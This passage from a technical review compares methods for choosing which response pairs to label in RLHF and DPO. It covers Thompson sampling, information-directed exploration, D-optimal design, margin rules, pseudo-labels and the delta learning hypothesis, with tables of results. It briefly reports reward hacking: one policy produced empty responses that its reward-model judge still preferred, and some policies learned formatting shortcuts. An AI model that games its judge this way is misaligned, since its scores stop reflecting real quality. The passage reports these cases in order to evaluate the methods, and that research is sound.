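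Some of this gain may come from better coverage of high-scoring responses rather than from the uncertainty estimates. For each test prompt, the final policy sampled 100 responses from the unchanged language model and returned the one with the highest learned reward. The returned responses were unusually high-scoring, while passive labels mostly covered ordinary ones. However, double Thompson sampling also did much better than Boltzmann exploration, which concentrates on high-scoring responses without using an uncertainty estimate. For one test prompt, the predictions under both rules favoured the wrong response at some point, but only those under double Thompson sampling later switched to the right one.

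### Selection inside an online loop

Much of the same team at Google DeepMind then combined selection with a policy that learns. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, started from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model after SFT and used 200,000 prompts, with one simulated label for each. They compared four methods:

| Method | Source of responses | When training happens | Pair that gets the label |
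|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | SFT model | Once, after all the labels | Two random responses |
| Periodic RLHF | Latest trained policy | From the SFT model again, after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | After every 64 labels | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | After every 64 labels | The two of 16 with the highest variance |

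The last method repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. Sample 16 responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs.
2. For every pair, compute the preference probability under each of 100 ensemble members.
3. Send the pair with the largest variance to the annotator.
4. Update the reward model with the 64 new labels.
5. Update the policy with the new reward model.

Each ensemble member sums the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one that learns from the labels. Where labels are plentiful, the second network can correct for the first. Elsewhere the random outputs remain, so the members disagree. The whole ensemble increases the number of parameters by less than 5%.

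Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or an earlier stopping point avoided the collapse, but the resulting policies were worse. Their solution, which they call an "affirmative nudge", changes how strongly the policy update reinforces a response $y$ when comparing it with $y'$. The strength becomes

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

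where $p$ comes from the reward model and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. The update uses each pair in both orders. If the better response has a 70% chance of winning, then without the nudge the strengths are $+0.2$ for it and $-0.2$ for the other, which add up to zero. With $\epsilon=0.05$, chosen here for illustration, they are $+0.25$ and $-0.15$, so the overall push is towards the policy's own responses.

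The paper shows that this prevents the collapse but doesn't establish why. It may work by counteracting a risk that Lambert describes for DPO, which is that the probability taken from a response goes to text that nobody has evaluated. A net push towards responses the policy already writes would counteract that risk.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration matched the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. At $1.30 per human label, it would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000.

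### How much came from selection

The tenfold saving comes from all the changes together. Even with pairs chosen at random, online RLHF did much better than offline RLHF. It had fresh responses, frequent updates and the nudge, and its policy update used more of what the reward model had learned by training on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses and on extra prompts without labels. The experiment doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

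The effect of selection is the difference between the last two methods in the table. Information-directed exploration reached higher win rates than online RLHF, but Asghari and colleagues plot this as curves and don't say how many labels selection alone saved. That saving must be less than the tenfold saving over offline training.

Even this comparison changed more than the selection rule, because the first three methods computed the reward with a single linear layer while information-directed exploration used small multilayer networks. Asghari and colleagues report that a multilayer head didn't improve the other methods, so the architecture probably doesn't explain the difference, but they give no figures. The policy also trains directly on the labelled pairs, so selection may have helped by giving the policy better contrasts to learn from as well as by improving the reward model.

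The selected pairs also avoid near-duplicates. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment on drinking water, the lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral." A much simpler rule that picked the two most different responses would also have avoided the first pair. The comparison didn't include such a rule, so it isn't clear how much of the gain required an ensemble.

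Asghari and colleagues also project that the saving would reach 1,000-fold at a million labels. This is an extrapolation from curves of the form

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

where $w(n)$ is the win rate against the SFT model after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. If $b_1$ belongs to information-directed exploration and $b_2$ to offline RLHF, the formula implies that the saving grows in proportion to $n^{\,b_1/b_2-1}$. To rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, $b_1$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_2$. If it were only 1.8 times as large, the saving would be about 230-fold.

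The projection also extends the offline curve to a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. Its formula assumes that every method's win rate keeps approaching 100%. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, every curve appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than the other method, no number of offline labels would be enough to match it, and the ratio would be meaningless. The measured tenfold saving is much better evidence than the projected saving.

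Human annotators could keep up with this loop, but only with unusual arrangements. If 64 people worked in parallel and each took five minutes per comparison, they would need about 26 hours to label all 313 batches (20,000 labels), plus time for updates. Periodic RLHF, which also did much better than offline RLHF, would be a better fit for a contract with weekly deliveries.

### Why the results differ from 2022

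Gleave and Irving's experiment differed from Asghari and colleagues' in almost every respect:

| | Gleave and Irving | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 417 million parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Ensemble | Fine-tuned copies of one model | 100 small members on one shared model |
| Candidates at each choice | 16 existing comparisons | 120 pairs of new responses to one prompt |
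| Labels | 4,096 from people | Up to 200,000 from a simulated annotator |
| Policy | None | Updated after every 64 labels |
| Measure of success | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's win rate |

A better ensemble probably isn't the whole explanation. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) put lightweight heads on a frozen 7-billion-parameter model and reused the same human-labeled Reddit comparisons. Selecting by BALD alone again did no better than random selection, even with language models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, so model size is an unlikely explanation too.

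Differences in the candidates and the labels are more plausible explanations. As Gleave and Irving warned, newly written responses may form more informative pairs than any in a fixed pool. Simulated labels also follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, unlike people's answers.

### Adding variety to disagreement

Melo and colleagues also found that BALD kept choosing similar comparisons. The Reddit pool contains about 14,000 different prompts, so each appears in six or seven comparisons on average. If the heads disagree about one comparison, they are likely to disagree about others with the same prompt. Melo and colleagues collected labels in batches of 320 and didn't update the heads within a batch, so a high-scoring prompt could appear several times in one batch. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

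Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards variety among the prompts:

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

$U$ is the BALD score. $D(x)$ is proportional to the distance from the prompt $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour in the language model's last hidden layer, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ counts the prompts already chosen within that distance, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. The constants $\beta$ and $d$ control the balance. When the method chooses a comparison, $n(x)$ goes up for similar prompts and their scores fall, even before the comparison is labelled. Almost every batch then contained only distinct prompts.

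BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict preferences equally well on Reddit summaries, and 68% fewer on news summaries, which weren't in the training pool. BALD alone also beat random selection on the news summaries. Removing either term from BAL-PM made it worse, as did replacing $U$ with total uncertainty, which includes the noise in people's answers. Because the labels came from real people, this is some of the best evidence for selecting by uncertainty.

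The savings would be smaller in practice, though, because Melo and colleagues used 33,083 further labelled comparisons to tune the method and decide when to stop training, more than the roughly 24,000 labels that each run selected. A smaller validation set might be enough, but they didn't test one. They also measured only how well the model predicted preferences and didn't train a policy with it. The variety term can also give nonsensical prompts high scores because they look unusual.

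Redundancy also explains Gleave and Irving's result less convincingly than it explains Melo and colleagues' own BALD runs. Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from a fresh random sample of 16, which limits how often they could select the same prompt.

A later test gave a different ranking. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with AI-generated labels for the preferences of synthetic personas and replaced 20% of them with the correct labels. They measured disagreement between three separately developed language models, much as Gleave and Irving had recommended. On four datasets, using this disagreement to choose which labels to replace removed 39–51% more error than choosing at random, compared with 34–41% more for BAL-PM.

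All the personas in a dataset answered the same prompts, which may be why variety among prompts added nothing. The measure also counts an improvement whenever a correct label replaces a wrong prediction, whether or not a model could learn anything from that label. The results are therefore better evidence about finding mistakes in AI-generated labels than about training a reward model efficiently.

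### Using one model instead of an ensemble

Applying optimal design to the last layer of a single reward model is another way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) trained a small neural network on a language model's embeddings and used the network's last hidden layer as the features. They compute a weighted information matrix from the difference in these features, $z$, and the predicted probability, $\hat p$, and look for a batch that gives this matrix a large determinant, as in a D-optimal design. Retraining the network updates the features, so the design is less likely to go out of date, although the language model's embeddings stay fixed.

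Finding the best batch exactly would mean comparing an enormous number of combinations. Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch by imagining that they label every candidate and calculating how much each one adds to the determinant of the resulting information matrix, $M$. This gives pair $i$ a score proportional to $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,z_i^\top M^{-1}z_i$. They then label the pairs with the highest scores. Common types of pair get low scores because $M$ already includes many of them, but a batch can still include several pairs of the same rare type.

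The rule is closely related to BALD. When the members of an ensemble differ only slightly, a label's expected information is about half the product of $p(1-p)$ and the variance of the reward difference. The greedy D-optimal rule uses the same product. Infomax and the rule in information-directed exploration use the variance of the predicted probability, which is about $p^2(1-p)^2$ times the variance of the reward difference, so they more strongly favour pairs with $p$ near one half. If the reward differences of two pairs are equally uncertain, but one is predicted to be 0 and the other 4, the first pair's D-optimal score is 14 times the second's, and the variance of its predicted probability is about 200 times the second's.

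Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, five random seeds and labels from an existing reward model. At each step, each method chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates. The researchers judged each resulting reward model by how well it ranked 500 responses to each test prompt and by the true reward of the response it ranked first.

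The D-optimal rule, and a version that also counts the information from earlier labels, gave the best and most stable results, ahead of an unweighted design and BatchBALD, a version of BALD designed for batches. Mukherjee and colleagues found that weights estimated from 100 or 200 labels made results worse. One likely reason for the difference is that Shen and colleagues re-estimated the weights after every batch, so early mistakes didn't determine the rest of the dataset. They show their results as learning curves, without an overall figure for labels saved.

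Smaller batches worked better for the D-optimal rules. They require more frequent retraining, but retraining the small network on 10,000 labels takes only a few minutes. All the methods also improved when the candidates included pairs of responses to different prompts, and the rule that picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50% improved most. A reward model can score any two responses, but an annotator would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than a correct answer about tax, and Shen and colleagues didn't test whether people can do that reliably.

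## Choosing pairs when training directly with DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer can't rank candidate pairs by how much an ensemble of reward models disagrees about them. The developer can instead rank them using the policy's own probabilities and gradients, which show how uncertain the policy is and how a label might change it. This avoids the need for a second model, but Asghari and colleagues found that methods without a reward model did worse.

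### Scores computed from the policy

The simplest score applies to prompts. Predictive entropy measures how unsure the policy is about what to write:

$$H(x)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\pi_\theta(y^{(n)}\mid x)$$

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) estimated entropy from $N=8$ sampled responses per prompt. But we can learn little about preferences from entropy. The responses to a request for a poem have high entropy even if the policy has learned exactly what kind of poem people like. Long responses also raise entropy, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens.

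The implicit reward margin does concern preferences. It is the difference between the policy's implicit rewards for two responses:

$$m=\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

The policy predicts that $y_1$ will win with probability $\sigma(m)$, so a large $|m|$ means a confident prediction. Before training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the margin can't rank pairs. Muldrew and colleagues accordingly saw no clear benefit from their first batch of 128 labels.

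A third score uses gradients. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, compute how each response's implicit reward would change with the model's parameters, and take the difference:

$$g=\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla_\theta\hat r_\theta(x,y_2),\qquad \text{score}=\sqrt{g^\top V^{-1}g}$$

Here $V$ is the sum of $gg^\top$ over the pairs already selected. This is the greedy unweighted design from optimal experimental design, with gradients in place of last-layer features. The score is high for pairs that would move the parameters in directions earlier pairs haven't covered. It doesn't require a linear reward, and the gradients change as the policy trains.

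A full gradient has one entry per parameter, far too many to store for thousands of pairs. Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection. They also scale the gradients to the same length, because long responses tend to produce smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short responses. Their theorem uses this score to bound the error in a reward difference, but only for very wide, fully connected networks. They acknowledge that part of the proof is missing for transformers, the architecture of language models.

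### Large margins or small ones

Muldrew and colleagues label the pairs with the largest margins. Their full procedure repeats four steps:

1. Draw a few thousand prompts at random. One version draws four or eight times as many and keeps those with the highest entropy.
2. Have the current policy write two responses to each prompt.
3. Label the 128 pairs with the largest $|m|$.
4. Go back to the original model and train it on all the labels so far.

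The idea is to find confident mistakes, which get the largest weights in DPO's updates. With a margin of 3, a pair gets a weight of 0.95 if the policy favors the wrong response, but only 0.05 if it favors the right one. Muldrew and colleagues found many more confident mistakes among the selected pairs than in random batches.

Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, arrive at the opposite rule. Before a label arrives, the DPO gradient has two possible lengths, one for each winner. They divide the mean of these lengths by their standard deviation, a measure that investors call the Sharpe ratio, so as to favour pairs that promise a large update whichever response wins. If both outcomes are equally likely, the ratio simplifies to

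$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{|1-e^{m}|}$$

The length of $g$ cancels, so the score depends only on the margin. It is about 1.1 for a margin of 3, 2.2 for a margin of 1, and grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. The rule therefore selects the smallest margins first, exactly reversing Muldrew and colleagues' ranking.

A second version weights the two outcomes by the policy's own predictions. Its score simplifies to $1/\sinh(|m|/2)$, which also falls steadily as the margin grows. Both versions therefore rank any set of candidates in the same order, so their results can differ only through random variation between runs. Belakaria and colleagues found that the two performed similarly and suggested that the policy's predictions might add nothing useful, but the identical rankings already explain the similarity.

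Which direction gives larger updates depends on how often confident predictions are wrong. At a margin of zero, the squared DPO weight is 0.25 whichever response wins. At a margin of $m$, if the policy is wrong a fraction $q$ of the time, the average squared weight is

$$q\,\sigma(m)^2+(1-q)\,\sigma(-m)^2$$

For very large margins this is close to $q$, so those pairs give larger updates only if the policy is wrong more than a quarter of the time. The threshold is 31% at a margin of 2. At a margin of 3 it is 27%, but a well-calibrated policy would be wrong only 5% of the time. Selecting large margins therefore suits an overconfident policy, such as a small model just trained for 50 passes over a few hundred labels. Even then, a large update does harm if the label is wrong and the policy was right.

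### Letting the policy label the easy pairs

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2025) uses a threshold instead of a ranking. Its theoretical algorithm, APPO, assumes a linear reward with $d$ features and collects a label only when $\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1}z}$ exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$, where $z$ is the feature difference and $M$ is the unweighted information matrix. Each label reduces the uncertainty in the direction of its $z$, so APPO collects at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels, however many pairs it processes.

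Let $\Delta$ be the smallest gap in reward between a best response and any worse one. If $\Gamma$ is about $\Delta/\sqrt d$, the remaining uncertainty is too small for a worse response to be mistaken for a best one. Ignoring logarithmic factors, APPO then needs about $d^2/\Delta^2$ labels and loses about $d^2/\Delta$ in total reward, and neither number grows with the length of training. But the developer must know or guess $\Delta$, and both bounds are large when $\Delta$ is small. With 100 features, rewards of at most 1, and a gap of 0.1, $d^2/\Delta^2$ is a million.

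The practical version, ADPO, shares its name with Kveton and colleagues' method but works differently. It uses the implicit reward margin and a threshold $\gamma$:

- If $|m|\le\gamma$, it asks for a label.
- If $|m|>\gamma$, it assumes that the policy's prediction is right and trains on this "pseudo-label" as though an annotator had given it.

Early in training, all the margins are small, so ADPO queries labels for nearly every pair. Over a full run on UltraFeedback's 62,000 pairs with $\gamma=1.3$, it queried only 16,000 labels.

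About 76% of the pseudo-labels agreed with the real labels. A margin above 1.3 corresponds to a predicted accuracy of at least 79%, so the policy was slightly overconfident. Real labels would have pulled these margins back towards 1.15 on average, which corresponds to 76%. A pseudo-label always pushes the margin further in the direction the policy already favours. Each push has a small weight, below 0.21, but there were more than 40,000 of them.

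These pushes seem to matter more than the choice of pairs. An earlier version of the paper, Ji, He and Gu (2024), is the source of the claim that ADPO needs about half as many labels as DPO. It reports averages over six standard benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Method | Labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, partway through training | 35,700 | 58.60 |
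| DPO, all pairs | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |

Ordinary DPO, which doesn't select pairs, made almost all of its improvement with the first 35,700 labels. Matching the results of the full dataset with half the labels is therefore weak evidence that a selection rule helps. When Ji and colleagues selected pairs but left out the pseudo-labels, the result was slightly worse than what ordinary DPO achieved with fewer labels.

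The pseudo-labels also had mixed effects. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher than full DPO on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, but 1.2 points lower on grade-school mathematics and 1.3 points lower on a broad knowledge test. With a lower threshold and 16,000 labels, the model's mathematics score fell to 20.4, below the 27.9 it scored before DPO.

The published version reports a larger gain, with an average of 65.88 for ADPO and 62.80 for DPO using all 62,000 labels. But its main benchmark results cover only three of the six tests, the three where ADPO scored higher in the earlier version. Training also differed between the versions, so ADPO may not have scored lower on the other tests again. In conversation tests scored by GPT-4, ADPO did slightly worse than DPO with this model and better with a second one.

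### Reported gains over random selection

The four methods have had quite different tests:

| Method | Models | Data | Source of labels | Reported gain over random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues (large margin) | GPT-2 (774M), Pythia (805M) | Film reviews, Reddit summaries | GPT-4 | 1–6 points in win rate |
| Ji and colleagues (ADPO) | Two 7B models | UltraFeedback, dpo-mix-7k | Existing dataset labels | About 0.4 benchmark points over DPO with slightly more labels |
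| Belakaria and colleagues (Sharpe ratio) | GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B, Llama-3-8B | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Reddit comments | Existing dataset labels | Up to 5 points in win rate |
| Lin and colleagues (gradients) | Gemma-2B, Qwen3-4B, Llama-2-7B | Reddit summaries, long answers to questions | A reward model | Higher average reward, shown only as curves |

Muldrew and colleagues report the clearest results, averaged over nine runs. With 512 labels on film reviews, random selection reached a win rate of 84%, the large-margin rule 87%, and the large-margin rule combined with entropy 89%. Random selection needed 768 labels to reach 88%, so the combined rule needed about a third fewer labels. On summaries, the large-margin rule reached 60% with 512 labels, and random selection reached 56%. Entropy alone helped little, and adding it to the margin didn't help consistently, so Muldrew and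 colleagues recommend using the margin alone.

Belakaria et al. selected each batch of 64 pairs from 384 existing ones and trained on 28,672 pairs in total. They used GPT-4o to compare the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Their candidates stayed fixed, whereas Muldrew et al. and Lin et al. kept generating new ones.

Lin and colleagues were more selective, labelling only 50 of 3,000 pairs in each round. Their method usually earned the highest reward, but the reward model that scored the responses also provided the labels, and they tested on only 100 prompts per task. In one setting the methods ended with similar results, which they attribute to larger models being less sensitive to selection. They also trained two versions of Gemma on different example responses and found that the best preference dataset for one was the worst for the other. This supports using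 the policy itself to choose its pairs, because a dataset selected for one model may not suit another.

### A test in which random selection did better

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection inside online DPO. They used Muldrew and colleagues' combined rule, which keeps the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest margins. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three runs for each combination of model, task and judge. The judges were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three sizes of GPT-5.

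Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations. Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection has little or no benefit, but it did worse than that in their results with GPT-5. The table's win rates are against the SFT model, and the same judge labelled the pairs and scored the results.

| Task | Model | Judge | Random selection | Active selection |
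|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

Random selection won all six comparisons. On general instructions, the policy trained with active selection was only about as good as the SFT model it started from.

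Active selection also took 20.2 times as long per cycle of labelling and training, at 181 seconds instead of 9. This slowdown is serious if a judge provides the labels, but it hardly matters with human annotators, because the extra 172 seconds are less than the five minutes Gleave and Irving allowed for one comparison.

The main exception is stability. Oh and colleagues measured how training changed each policy's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness with the Beaver judge, accuracy changed by −9.55 ± 15.90 points under random selection and +0.06 ± 0.36 under active selection. With the DeBERTa judge, the changes were −12.35 ± 14.08 and −0.39 ± 0.84.

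The results behind these averages are very uneven. An average of −9.55 ± 15.90 over three runs would result if one run lost about 28 points and the other two barely changed. One collapse in three runs under random selection, compared with none in three under active selection, is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapses. The average fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations under random selection and in three under active selection. In one of those three, Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions with DeBERTa, random selection was stable and active selection lost 9.42 ± 18.90 points.

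You can't tell from the win rates which runs collapsed. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the responses got shorter, and by step 500 every sampled response was empty. Beaver still rated them above the SFT model's responses more than 70% of the time. This is a clear case of overoptimization and a good reason to test a policy on something other than the judge used to train it.

### Why the results disagree

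Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already so informative that random pairs work well. They also think that modern base models need only light steering, which leaves little for selection to improve. These explanations could account for a tie, but not for active selection losing by 19 points with Qwen3-1.7B. That loss suggests that active selection chose worse pairs than random selection would have.

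The other experiments also suggest that the candidate pool is not the main cause. Muldrew and colleagues generated their candidates from the current policy too, as did Lin and colleagues, and both groups found gains over random selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* compared selection rules within a single pipeline and found that some beat random selection while others did worse. A stronger base model may reduce the gains, as Lin and colleagues observed, but Belakaria and colleagues still report an improvement with Llama-3-8B.

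The results depend heavily on the judge. Active selection lost every comparison with GPT-5 as the judge, but won all three with Skywork as the judge on general instructions, where several runs collapsed. Muldrew and colleagues still found gains with a capable judge, using GPT-4 for both labels and evaluation.

The remaining explanation is the selection rule and how it was used. Muldrew and colleagues returned to the original model after every batch and retrained it on at most 768 labels, while Oh and colleagues kept updating the same policy for 625 steps. As a policy learns, more of the pairs with large margins are ones it already ranks correctly, and labels on those pairs barely change it. Lin and colleagues give the same explanation for their results on Llama-2, where the large-margin rule did well in the first round but then did worse than random selection.

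Smaller updates might also explain why active selection sometimes prevented a collapse, because a policy that learns less has less opportunity to exploit its judge. But this can't be the whole explanation. When DeBERTa judged harmlessness, actively trained policies won about 97% of comparisons and mostly kept their benchmark scores, so they had learned a lot from that judge.

The large-margin rule therefore seems the most likely cause, but Oh and colleagues tested no other selection rule. Running the small-margin and gradient rules in the same setup would show whether the problem is specific to the large-margin rule or applies to active selection in online DPO generally.

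A developer can check whether large-margin pairs are worth labelling by getting labels for one random batch of pairs and counting how often the policy's confident predictions are wrong. Ji and colleagues' figure was 24%, just under the 25% at which large-margin pairs start to give bigger updates than small-margin ones.

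## Choosing between close calls and clear contrasts

Using the policy's own implicit rewards, Muldrew and colleagues select pairs with a large margin between the two responses, while Belakaria and colleagues select pairs with a small one. Researchers also disagree about the quality gap, which is how much better one response is than the other in the eyes of annotators or a judge. Some want labels on close calls, where the winner is in doubt, while others want clear contrasts, where one response is much better.

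### Labelling the pairs still in doubt

A G-optimal design tries to estimate every reward difference precisely, whether it is large or small. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that it is enough to know which response is better. The difference matters for pairs like these:

| Pair | Estimated reward difference | Confidence interval | Half-width | Half-width minus estimate |
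|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 to 5 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A rule that selects the pair with the widest interval, such as Das and colleagues' APO, would choose pair A. But A's whole interval is above zero, so its winner is already fairly certain. A rule that selects the pair with the prediction closest to 50% would choose C. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule chooses B, which has the highest value in the last column. That value, which they call the remaining uncertainty, is how much the interval must shrink before it lies entirely on one side of zero.

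The reasoning starts from an ideal division of the labelling budget. If $\pi(z)$ is the share of labels that pair $z$ receives, Zhao and Jun look for the shares that solve

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_z\ \frac{\sqrt{z^\top M(\pi)^{-1}z}}{|\eta^\top z|},\qquad M(\pi)=\sum_z\pi(z)\,p_z(1-p_z)\,zz^\top$$

The numerator is proportional to the standard error of the pair's estimated reward difference, and the denominator is the true size of that difference. A G-optimal design uses only the numerator. Including the denominator means that a pair with a reward difference of 0.1 needs an estimate ten times as precise as a pair with a difference of 1, which takes roughly 100 times as many labels.

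Nobody knows $\eta$ in advance, so a second algorithm approximates these shares in rounds. It starts with labels from a G-optimal design, estimates the rewards, and drops every pair whose estimated difference exceeds a threshold. It then halves the threshold and designs the next round for the pairs that remain. The proof requires labels that don't depend on earlier answers, so the algorithm finishes by collecting a second label for every label from these rounds.

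Zhao and Jun prove that the greedy rule can save many labels. In an example with 100 unrelated pairs, 99 have a reward difference of 1 and one has a difference of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule based on interval width needs $100/0.1^2=10{,}000$ labels to settle every winner, while the greedy rule needs $100+1/0.1^2=200$. But half of those 200 labels go to the close pair, whose better response wins only 52.5% of the time. Getting that pair wrong would lower the reward by only 0.1. The theory counts every wrong winner equally, so following it can use many labels on comparisons that hardly matter.

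Zhao and Jun trained a linear reward on features from a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using existing human labels from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences better than random selection, APO, D-optimal design and two other rules. D-optimal design did well early and then improved more slowly, while choosing the pairs with predictions closest to 50% started slowly and caught up later.

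Zhao and Jun also had each reward model pick the best of eight responses to 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and the greedy rule beat all five alternatives at all three budgets. Its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The use of real human labels makes the results more convincing than most simulations, but they didn't train a policy.

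### Learning from the gap itself

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) study the policy instead of the reward model. They hypothesize that DPO can improve a policy using two responses that are no better than the policy's own, as long as one is better than the other.

They first tested this with a countable quality, the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the number fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the number rose to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference reduced the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. With DPO, the model had learned the direction of the difference between the paired responses and went far beyond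 the examples.

For general quality, Geng and colleagues paired each response from a small model with one from an even smaller model in the same family, and always counted the larger model's response as better. The table shows the average scores of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 11 benchmarks after DPO.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
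| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| The same Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, relabelled by GPT-4o | 62.9 |
| Tülu 3's original dataset | 63.0 |

The original Tülu 3 dataset used responses from much stronger models and about $10,000 of GPT-4o judgements. The best size-based dataset matched it without any labels.

To see how large the gap should be, the researchers formed all 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate their responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark scores rose with the average gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The quality of the winning response also mattered, but only up to about the policy's own level. Two datasets made the policy worse. Their winning responses came from the 72B model, and their losing responses came from the 32B model in one and the 14B model in the other. Both the winning and losing responses were much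 better than the policy's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof for logistic regression. Each of the two models that supply labels has a parameter vector that points partly in the right direction, and the better model's vector points further that way. Training moves the student model along the difference between the two vectors. This difference also points partly in the right direction, even if both models are worse than the student. With enough parameters, the two models' errors rarely line up with the student's own, though training for too long can still fit the two models' errors.

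Developers have since used the method. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a failed attempt to improve the previous version's preference data by having stronger models write the responses. The developers think all the responses were too good to provide a useful contrast. Data judged by GPT worked significantly better when the quality gap within each pair was deliberately kept large. Combining this data with size-based pairs worked better still, because the two kinds of data helped on different tasks.

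### Shortcuts in pairs from two models

If the same two models write every pair, the policy can learn to tell the models apart instead of learning what makes a response good. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single irrelevant feature, such as bullet points, can predict the winner. If the larger model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the smaller model in a share $p_r$, the best accuracy is

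$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If 90% of winning responses and 30% of losing ones use bullet points, bullet points alone would identify the winner about 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't help, because every batch has the same difference in formatting.

Real pairs contained clues like this. Qwen3-4B's response was longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset that used many models and a judge. On mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting scored 83% at telling apart the responses of two OLMo 2 models and 100% for another two models, where chance would be 50%.

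Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the many-model dataset raised its average on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training on size-based pairs lowered it by 0.1 points on average. The policies trained on size-based pairs became much better at predicting the winners in their training data, which suggests they were learning the shortcuts.

This conflicts with the results of Geng and colleagues, who trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on size-based pairs and matched the results from the OLMo 2 dataset. The two groups used different policies and different models to write the responses, and Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen 2.5 pair that had worked best. A difference in model size evidently isn't enough to guarantee useful data.

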